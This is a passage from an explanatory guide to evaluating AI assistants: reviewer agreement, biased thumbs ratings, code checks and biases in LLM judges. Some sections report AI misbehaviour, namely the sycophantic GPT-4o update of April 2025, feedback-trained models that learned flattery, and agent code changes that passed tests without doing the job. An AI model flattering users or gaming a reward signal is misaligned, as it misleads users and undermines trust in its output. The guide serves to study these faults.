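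Most researchers use two or three reviewers. The shop could reasonably have all its reviewers score the same 100 answers, which is enough for a rough measure of agreement, and then divide the remaining answers among them.

### Agreement on each criterion

Krippendorff's alpha, the alternative to Cohen's kappa, can also handle scores that are counts instead of passes and fails. It is defined in terms of disagreement:

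α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores, whichever outputs they belong to. Alpha is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly, 0 if two scores for the same output differ as much as two scores picked at random, and negative if they differ more. For counts, the difference is usually measured as the squared gap between the scores, so a disagreement between 1 fault and 5 weighs sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

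Suppose two reviewers count the faults in four answers and record 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 2 and 3, 5 and 5. The average squared gap between scores for the same answer is 0.25, and the average over all pairs of scores is 8.25, so alpha is 0.97. If they instead record 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1, 0 and 0, they still differ by one fault on one answer, but the answers are more alike. The average over all pairs falls to 0.54, and alpha falls to 0.53. A low alpha can therefore result from outputs that hardly vary as well as from unreliable reviewers.

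Song and colleagues show how much agreement can differ between criteria. Three researchers from the project, all experienced in this kind of text, scored 240 outputs, 60 from each of four systems. An "incorrect fact" contradicts the data, while a "not checkable" statement is one the data can't confirm. This table gives alpha for reviewers' agreement on which words to mark, the number of faults in each output, and the average number of faults per system.

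| Type of fault | Words marked | Faults per output | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All faults | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Reviewers mostly agree more about whole systems than about single outputs, because averaging evens out their differences. They can rank systems consistently and still disagree about which sentence is wrong. The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on only four systems.

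Averaging doesn't help at all for "misleading". Song and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, which seems right. Two LLM judges working from the same categories also had trouble marking the same words as misleading, so more careful reviewers would probably not have solved the problem. Rarity may be part of the reason too, since an LLM judge found misleading statements in only 32 of the 240 outputs and incorrect facts in 93, but reviewers agreed well about "other" faults, which the judge found in just 40.

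The overall alpha of 0.90 doesn't reveal this disagreement. A team that reported only that number might rank its systems by how misleading they are, using scores on which reviewers barely agree. The shop would do better to replace "misleading" with questions that people can answer consistently, such as whether the reply mentions that the customer has to pay the return postage.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who Annotates in NLP?* when they scored how well research papers describe their human reviewers. Alpha averaged 0.585 across all categories. It was above 0.8 for plainly stated facts such as pay, but lower where scorers had to interpret vague descriptions, such as those of reviewers' expertise.

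### Settling disputes

Reviewers should record their verdicts before any discussion, and the team should measure agreement on those first verdicts. It then needs a rule for resolving disagreements. About 30% of the papers Mei and colleagues read describe such a rule. The most common was a majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion until everyone agreed (17%).

Voting is quick, but it can overrule the only person who noticed a mistake. For example, two reviewers might pass the kettle answer when the third has correctly pointed out that it promises refunds within 90 days. Discussion would reveal the mistake, but it takes longer and a senior colleague can dominate it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues combined the two approaches. Two people scored each item separately and discussed their differences, and a third person decided whatever they couldn't settle.

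Some teams give more weight to reviewers who have been more accurate. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) includes this among the remedies it collects from four decades of research. The weighting works for questions with a right answer, but on matters of taste it mostly rewards reviewers for agreeing with the majority.

Discarding disputed outputs is usually a mistake, because the remaining items are easier than the original set. Both reviewer agreement and an LLM judge's performance will look better on them than they would in real use. Some of the papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues kept only items on which every reviewer agreed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues left out 20 of 61 papers because they were too complex or because reviewers could not settle a basic question about them.

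### Whether anyone could repeat the review

A team has to repeat its review for later releases, often with different reviewers, and published research is a poor model for this. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched for earlier human evaluations that they could repeat in a coordinated study. Only 13% of papers were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a lower estimate, that about 5% of human evaluations are repeatable from public information alone. These figures measure how many evaluations could be repeated, not how many of the original results would hold up.

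More recent surveys suggest that documentation has improved, but not enough. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 scoring and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the agreed human answers about as well as one person matched another. The papers gave some information about recruitment for around 90% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34% and mentioned training for only 19%. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after that, even though the main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Researchers also documented evaluations of model outputs less fully than the creation of datasets. The survey selected papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract, so reporting in the wider literature may be worse.

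Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper had seven. Among papers with more than one reviewer, only about half reported a figure for agreement. A missing detail doesn't prove bad practice, because good researchers may not report everything they did. Specialists also make reporting mistakes. Mei and colleagues give their own agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81%, but as 73% in the sample paragraph they offer as a model for other authors.

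Unlike a researcher with a page limit, a company can save the exact rubric and instructions, the sampling method, the training examples, every reviewer's raw verdicts and the rule for disputes. To check whether that record is good enough, the company can give it to two colleagues who took no part in the review and ask them to score 50 of the old answers without further help. If their pass rate is far from the original one, the procedure depends on something that nobody wrote down.

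### Fatigue, drift and borrowed verdicts

According to James, long sessions without breaks tire reviewers and make their verdicts more variable. Tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reason. A flat fee per item has a similar effect, because it pays careful people less per hour. James recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work takes.

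A reviewer's standards can also drift over weeks. A support manager who has read 300 dull answers may accept things she would have failed on the first day. If the shop scores the old version in week one and the new version in week three, her drift will look like an improvement. Mixing the versions in every batch prevents this. To measure drift, the shop can add 30 answers from the first batch to a later one without telling her. If she passed 24 the first time and 29 the second, her standard has probably loosened.

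Length and a confident tone can sway a reviewer who has no time to check the facts. The test that Chen and colleagues propose for LLM judges also works for human reviewers. The shop pads half of a set of correct answers with sentences that add no information, and rewrites half of a set of wrong answers in a more confident tone. Different reviewers see the different versions. If padding or confidence raises the pass rate, the reviewers are rewarding style. One remedy is to have them look up the relevant rule and score the answer against it before they judge clarity or tone.

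A newer risk is that a reviewer pastes the output and the rubric into a language model and copies its verdict. The team then pays a person's wage for an automated score, and its agreement checks stop working because reviewers who consult the same model will agree closely. If two out of three reviewers copy the same verdict, it wins the majority vote. When the team later tests an LLM judge against these labels, it will partly be comparing one language model with another and may overestimate the judge's accuracy.

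No single check will catch this reliably. Scoring times too short for reading are a warning sign, as are comments with nearly identical wording. The team can also have a few popular models judge the same outputs. If a reviewer agrees with one of them much more than with her colleagues, it is worth asking her to explain some verdicts in person, though she may just happen to judge as the model does. The problem is easier to prevent with a small group of known reviewers on hourly pay than with an anonymous crowd. The instructions should also state what help is allowed, for example that reviewers may look up a medical term but may not ask a chatbot whether the answer passes.

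### When reviewers really do differ

Low agreement can come from carelessness, a vague rubric or a real difference of opinion, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which. Asking reviewers to score some outputs a second time helps to tell these causes apart. A reviewer who often contradicts her own earlier verdicts is tired, careless or unsure what the rubric means. If two reviewers are each consistent but disagree, the team should ask for their reasons. Sometimes they have read the rubric differently, and rewording it more clearly resolves the disagreement.

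Reviewers can disagree even when they understand both the answer and the policy. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 31, and the assistant politely refuses. One manager thinks a good assistant would have offered to ask for an exception, while another thinks exceptions are unfair to customers who don't ask. James cites research in which people from different countries labeled the same English posts very differently when asked to identify hate speech. Calling one group's labels errors would be arbitrary.

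Keeping such disagreement preserves useful information that a single score loses. Suppose ten reviewers score two versions of the assistant. With the first, everyone passes the same 70% of answers and fails the rest. With the second, seven reviewers pass every answer and the other three fail every answer. The average score is 70% for both, and a majority vote puts the second version at 100%. But the first version has a set of bad answers to fix, while the second has a style that three of the ten reviewers dislike. If those three are the only older reviewers, the second version may annoy all of the shop's older customers.

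The team has to choose how to turn the reviewers' verdicts into a decision about whether to release. Suppose three reviewers score 100 answers. All three pass 78 of them, two pass another 9, one passes another 6, and nobody passes the last 7. The pass rate is 87% by majority vote, 86% by averaging all the verdicts, and 78% if a pass has to be unanimous. With a baseline of 85%, the release goes ahead under the first two rules but not under the third.

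All of these rules are easy to apply consistently, but none is more objective than the others. The team should choose one before it sees the results, based on how serious a mistake would be. A majority is enough for tone. For a safety warning, a single expert's objection might be enough to delay the release until someone has looked into it. The shop should settle questions of fact, such as the length of the refund period, by looking up the answer instead of counting votes. For everything else, it can report the 15 split verdicts next to the pass rate, so that whoever approves the release can see how much the rate depends on the choice of rule.

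## Reading the feedback users leave in the product

Feedback that users leave in the product costs little and comes from the people the product is for. But it is hard to turn into a pass rate, because most users rate nothing and the rest choose what to rate, whereas reviewers score the outputs a team gives them.

### The signals, and how little they cover

The most direct signals are thumbs up or down, star ratings and written comments. Only the comments explain what went wrong, but few people write them. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why chatbot users seldom give detailed feedback, cites earlier findings that thumbs and short replies are noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

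Users also give feedback in their follow-up messages without meaning to rate anything. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort complaints in these messages into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something the answer left out. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare.

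Silence is harder to interpret, because a customer who abandons a chat may have found what she needed or may have given up. A further message is ambiguous too. On a social chatbot it suggests that the user is enjoying the conversation, but on a support line it often means that the first answer didn't work.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared thumbs ratings with the tone of users' follow-up messages, using nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and left a rating in only 2% of conversations. A language model classified the tone of every message that followed an answer. It found a negative tone in about 7% of turns and a positive one in about 1%, together more than 13 times the coverage of thumbs ratings. Its labels matched those of two researchers on 75% of a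 sample, and on 85% of the negative messages. The researchers had to separate out pasted error messages first, because the model mistook them for complaints.

Detecting every kind of feedback is harder than detecting tone. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, whole conversations to label, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

All of these signals arrive late. A team gets none until real people are using the new version, and the customer may not learn for days whether the replacement kettle works. Whether people keep using the product takes even longer to find out, and it doesn't show which answer put them off. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to return in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15.

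In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns each live user to the old or new version, then compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, return visits or complaints. Because the assignment is random, the test can show which version users respond to better, though not how many of either version's answers are good.

### How 83% can look like 33%

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 830 are good. If 2% of the customers who get a good answer click thumbs up and 20% of those who get a bad one click thumbs down, the shop receives about 17 thumbs up and 34 thumbs down, so only 33% of its ratings are positive.

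The general relation is

share of positive ratings = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b),

where q is the true share of good answers, a is the share of satisfied users who click and b is the share of dissatisfied users who click. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the ratings give the right answer on average, however few people click. In the shop's case b is ten times a, a systematic error that more ratings would not remove.

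The share of positive ratings can also change when the quality of the answers doesn't. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to see and 4% of satisfied customers now click it, the share rises from 33% to 49%.

User feedback can be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, analysed 563,612 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and 79.8% were positive. The true share of good answers could be higher or lower, since people who click may differ from those who don't. A team therefore can't assume that its own ratings are too pessimistic and adjust them upward.

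### Correcting for who clicks

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites one deployment in which raw feedback put quality at 34%, against a reported true figure of 83%. The numbers come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which shares an author and a method with the later paper. It is a defensive publication, a disclosure that companies use to stop others from patenting an idea. The later paper describes the 83% as "recovered", so it appears to be the output of the correction and not a count by reviewers. The case therefore shows how large a correction can be, but it doesn't show that this correction was accurate.

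The method starts by reweighting the ratings. Software groups the conversations by topic and calculates the share of positive ratings in each group. It then averages those shares, weighting each by how common its topic is among all conversations, rated or not. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy customers leaving ratings more often within a topic. The shop's 1,000 answers show the difference (counts are rounded).

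| | Order tracking | Refunds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 720 | 110 | 830 |
| Thumbs up | 14 | 2 | 17 |
| Thumbs down | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Positive share of ratings | 47% | 11% | 33% |

Weighting 47% by 800 answers and 11% by 200 gives 40%. That is slightly better than 33%, but still less than half the true figure.

More elaborate statistics can't recover the share of good answers from the clicks alone. For each topic, the shop knows only the number of ratings and how many are positive. From these two numbers it would have to work out the share of good answers, the click rate for good answers and the click rate for bad ones. A good assistant whose dissatisfied users are more likely to click can get exactly the same ratings as a bad one whose users are all equally likely to click.

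Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside knowledge about click rates. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers scoring 7 or more as good and simulated users who clicked at different rates depending on the topic and on whether the answer was good. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

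| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
| Raw ratings | 26% |
| Reweighting by topic | 36% |
| Reweighting with rough knowledge of click rates | 55% |

The most accurate method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with wide margins around both numbers. Its error stayed between 4 and 13 percentage points as the simulated bias varied. In the main test, the Bayesian models without these assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points.

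This result is useful, but the experiment used simulated users who always rated honestly, and it treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. When satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked at the same rate, the raw ratings were off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. Even in the main test, the method's 95% interval was typically about 40 points wide.

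A team also needs the click rates, which Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating from the product's dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of all answers are good. The shop has 34 thumbs down and 17 thumbs up, so this method gives a ratio of 2, although the real ratio is 10. Correcting the 33% with a ratio of exactly 2 gives 50%, which is the assumption the shop started with. The wide margins reduce this problem but don't remove it.

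A small human review is a better source. If reviewers score 100 randomly chosen answers and pass 83, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. At $4 a score, the review costs $400. The shop can also use the result to estimate how often customers click. If about 830 of its 1,000 answers were good and they produced 17 thumbs up, roughly 2% of satisfied customers click, compared with 20% of dissatisfied ones by the same calculation. The shop can reuse these rates, with some caution, until it changes the buttons or its customers change.

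For an A/B test, the number of thumbs down per 1,000 answers is easier to interpret than the share of positive ratings, because it depends on only one of the two click rates. If quality fell from 83% to 75% and people clicked as before, thumbs down would rise from 34 to 50 per 1,000. With one answer per customer, the shop would need about 2,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in quality. Reviewers would need about 400 from each. The live answers are much cheaper to collect, but some customers get the worse version.

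### Why thumbs misled Meta's training

Training a model on a biased signal can do more damage than only reporting the signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, meaning how many people chatted with the characters and how much. To use the feedback, the team trained separate models to predict whether a user would click thumbs up, send another message within ten minutes, or react in other ways.

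In a small study, the predictions of thumbs up and of further messages ranked the versions in much the same order as the team's main scoring model, which had learned from trained annotators' preferences. The team still found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the thumbs when the character asked a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the thumbs model scored wordy answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model gave flattery higher scores.

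The other two problems came from the context. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between activities such as romantic role play and image generation, so a model could predict thumbs quite well by recognising the activity, without judging the answer. The model also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If the shop trained its assistant on thumbs, the assistant might stop asking for the order number and thank people warmly instead.

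Nie and colleagues ended up using the two predictions only as extra scores when choosing example answers for training. The main scoring model also had limits. It rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has overfitted to the scoring model.

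Meta's tests typically gave each version to about 10% of users, which is enough to detect small changes in behaviour. The tests revealed the problem with the twelfth version because engagement was what the team wanted to measure. A/B tests are much less useful when users like something that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more favourable ratings than the average conversation. These ratings again come from people who chose to click, so the pattern may not hold for all users.

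### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update with this kind of fault passed the company's review. OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

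OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially judged that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI didn't show that the thumbs signal caused the problem on its own.

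Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and a small A/B test. Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

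Despite a vague objection, the company went ahead with the update because users had responded well. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it was partly measuring thumbs-up ratings, which the update had just trained the model to earn. A version that had learned to flatter people into clicking would probably do well on such a test.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

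OpenAI then changed its review process so that, it said, problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on trials more weight, and planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually specific about a mistake that other teams could easily make.

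### When the content of a complaint helps

Feedback can be much more useful when a team reads what people wrote. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, once with the complaint and once without. They first filtered out the complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, about half of the total, such as when someone asked for any pasta recipe and then wanted a vegan one.

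The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 89% of the issues when it was given the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. But a stronger model used as a judge often failed to recognise the improvement. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the remaining cases, it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie.

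The judge saw the original question and the two answers, but not the complaint. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that the returns address it gave her closed last year. A judge without that information could easily prefer the better-written answer with the old address. (The next section deals with judges' other errors.)

Liu and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to questions that had drawn complaints. On one of their two collections, a scoring model given only the original question scored the answers written with the complaint above those written from scratch just 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, which is still no advantage.

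They also trained small models on both sets of new answers. Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, in three of four comparisons, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. On conversations from one source, for example, the Vicuna model's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench and fell from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the earlier result on scorers that couldn't recognise a genuine fix. The jump from 19% to 48% only partly supports that explanation, since the answers written with the complaint still didn't win. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason for the WildBench result. Its questions contain clear instructions, and training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow instructions less closely. Both explanations could be true, because a complaint can help to repair one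 answer even if training on it doesn't improve every future answer.

The figures for real users also depend on a weak check. A separate LLM judge, which was given the complaint, assessed whether each issue had been fixed. It may therefore have favoured answers that visibly responded to the complaint, whether or not they were correct. When people checked 63 of its verdicts, their agreement with it was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). The 34% and 54% have the same weakness, because this judge's verdicts also determined which cases were included in the comparison.

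Don-Yehiya and colleagues have firmer evidence from 2,000 answers in which they had planted an error. In the check against people on these answers, agreement had a kappa of 0.81. Feedback explaining the correction raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. When only one answer was corrected, the judge that compared answers picked it just 55% of the time. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong raised their success rates by 3 to 10 points. A thumbs down gives about the same information, so it can be useful even without a comment.

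### Using feedback to find failures

User feedback is better suited to finding failures than to estimating a pass rate. A team can find a fault if just a few of the users who run into it complain, but to estimate a pass rate it also needs to know about the users who left no feedback.

In the shop's example, all 34 answers with a thumbs down are bad, and reviewers would have to read about 200 randomly chosen answers to find as many bad ones. Some real customers will click thumbs down on a correct refusal, but reading the answers they reject is still a quick way to find faults. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, which also supports Husain and Shankar's advice to read unusually long conversations.

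The team should check each complaint against the policy before it changes anything. It should also read some answers that users praised or didn't rate, because people like some faulty answers. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund within 90 days, the customer may well click thumbs up. More worryingly, Liu and colleagues found that users praised models for carrying out harmful requests that the models should have refused.

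Once a reviewer has confirmed a fault, the team can add it to the test set. Suppose twelve customers complain that a shop's assistant didn't tell them where to send a kettle. The shop can write a test for this the same day, but it should have reviewers look at a random sample of answers before deciding how urgent the fix is, because twelve complaints could come from twelve bad answers or from several hundred.

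## Choosing an automated scorer, and the errors it makes

The simplest kind of scorer is enough to test for the missing return address. A few lines of code can search the reply for the shop's postcode and fail the reply if the postcode is absent. Other faults need more flexible scorers, which cost more and make errors that are harder to notice. A team should therefore use the simplest scorer that can detect the fault it is looking for.

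| Scorer | What it can decide | Typical error | Same score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or exact-match check | Whether a required item is there, or a fixed answer is right | Rejects a correct answer in another form | Yes |
| Unit test | Whether code, or an agent's action, has the required effect | Misses anything nobody wrote a test for | Usually |
| Overlap with a reference answer | Whether the wording resembles a stored answer | Passes a small but serious mistake | Yes |
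| LLM judge | Whether free text meets a written criterion | Passes plausible mistakes or rewards style | Often |

### Checks written in code

A format check can test whether a reply has fewer than 150 words or contains the order number. An exact-match check suits questions with one right answer, such as whether the assistant filed a request under "refund" or "replacement". It rejects "thirty days" if the stored answer is "30 days", so programmers usually convert numbers and capital letters to a standard form first. The postcode check, like the search for the word "replacement", can pass a bad answer, such as one that tells the customer not to send anything to that address.

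A unit test runs software and checks the result. The equivalent for an agent is a test that checks the database after the conversation. In the kettle case, the test should require exactly one replacement order and no refund, because a test that only looked for a replacement would pass an agent that had ordered two. Unit tests normally give the same result each time, but those that depend on the clock, a network connection or random numbers can pass on one run and fail on the next.

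SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, shows how much unit tests can miss. It gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the model's change must then pass one set of tests that fails until the fault is fixed and another that checks that everything else still works.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers, the people who run these projects, would accept changes that pass the tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed human-written changes so that METR could estimate how inconsistent their decisions were. After METR adjusted for that inconsistency, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. According to daily.dev, their acceptance rate was on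 average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

Some of the rejected changes were poorly written, which tests don't measure. But others broke unrelated code or failed to do the main job, and tests are supposed to catch that. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, but the result does show that a perfectly repeatable score can overstate how much of the work is usable.

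Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write many tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail. For example, a test might call a new function by a name that the task description doesn't mention.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored free text by counting the words and phrases it shared with a reference answer written by a person. The best-known measures are BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

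Suppose the shop's reference answer is "You can return the kettle within 30 days for a full refund." A reply that changes 30 to 90 contains 11 of the reference's 12 words, so it scores 92% on the simplest version of ROUGE. The reply "We give your money back if you send it to us in the first 30 days" is correct but contains only four of the 12 words, so it scores 33%. Newer measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. They handle paraphrases much better, but a changed number or a missing "not" may still barely affect the score. Overlap scores cost little to compute and are still useful for finding answers that have changed a lot since the last version, but they are a poor way to decide which answers are right.

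### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge consists of a prompt, a model and some code that reads the verdict. The prompt starts with the criterion. "Fail the answer if it offers a refund more than 30 days after purchase" is a better criterion than "Is the answer good?", which doesn't specify what the shop means by "good".

Each prompt should contain one criterion, or at most a few. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on single rules with their verdicts on long lists that included the same rules. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this to be regulated medical advice when it checked only the rule against such advice, but found no violation when it checked 57 rules at once. When verdicts differed, the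 one from the long list was almost always more lenient, and inconsistencies increased with the number of rules for every model tested. Clearer rules and further training helped, but asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

The next choice is what evidence to give the judge. *LLM Evaluation* (Raja, 2026) gives the example of a support bot that offers 60 days for a return when the policy allows 30. A judge that sees only the answer cannot check the deadline. Likewise, if the assistant writes "You have 90 days to return it for a full refund" about the kettle, the reply is polite, clear and plausible, since some shops do allow 90 days. Adding the refund policy to the judge's prompt would solve this problem, but using a stronger model wouldn't. The judge also needs the order record, because a customer who remembers buying the kettle five weeks ago may have bought it 25 days ago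 and be entitled to a refund. If the policy in the prompt is out of date, the judge will consistently reject correct answers.

Raja ran two judges on his own articles and code. One was given only the finished page and reported jargon and a wrong title. The other was also given the source files and reported wrong counts and unsupported explanations. He had no human labels, so he could not measure how accurate either judge was.

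The prompt then has to ask for a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation. In simplified form it is

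ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance).

It is 1 if both groups give every item the same score, and it falls if one group is stricter or the groups disagree about which items are better.

| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
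| Answers to open questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but not for every task, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The task mattered far more than the scale. The judges' scores were close to people's on sentence similarity, but not on summaries or open questions, which are more like a support assistant's replies. Models' scores were also inconsistent when the scale changed, especially on MT-Bench, so a score out of 5 from one release isn't reliably comparable with a score out of 10 from the next. The study didn't include pass-or-fail verdicts, so it isn't evidence against Husain and Shankar's advice to use them.

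The prompt should also fix the output format, usually with the reasons before the verdict, because a model writes in order and reasons that come after the verdict can't influence it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 65%, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research (2026) similarly found that a model's built-in reasoning mode improved small judges but left the strongest ones essentially unchanged. The code that reads the verdicts should count missing or garbled ones separately, not as passes.

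Finally, the team decides how often to run the judge on each answer. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Taking the majority of several runs reduces random error, but if the judge isn't given the policy, every run will pass the 90-day offer. Apollo Research tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, some with deliberately inserted failures, and found that combining different models worked better than rerunning one.

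### Order, length and formatting

Soumik re-tested older claims about bias, using five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. He wrote pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call equal. In some pairs, one answer was almost three times as long but added no facts. In others, both answers had the same content but one used Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so a 70% to 30% split gives 0.40.

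| Judge | Towards longer answers | Towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Soumik was probably too optimistic in concluding that order bias, a serious problem in earlier studies, is now negligible. He showed each judge two identical answers, and no judge's preference for a position exceeded 0.04. But a judge can easily call identical answers a tie, and order has more influence when the choice is hard. Norman and colleagues used real answers that differed, and found a 12.5-point bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to about 0.25 on Soumik's scale. Among the judges whose consistency they tested, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, and on 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench.

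The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's tests, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges by between 1.5 and 11 points. A tie is always wrong on such pairs, so the method discards some correct verdicts. A team can avoid this by recording a disagreement as unresolved rather than as a tie.

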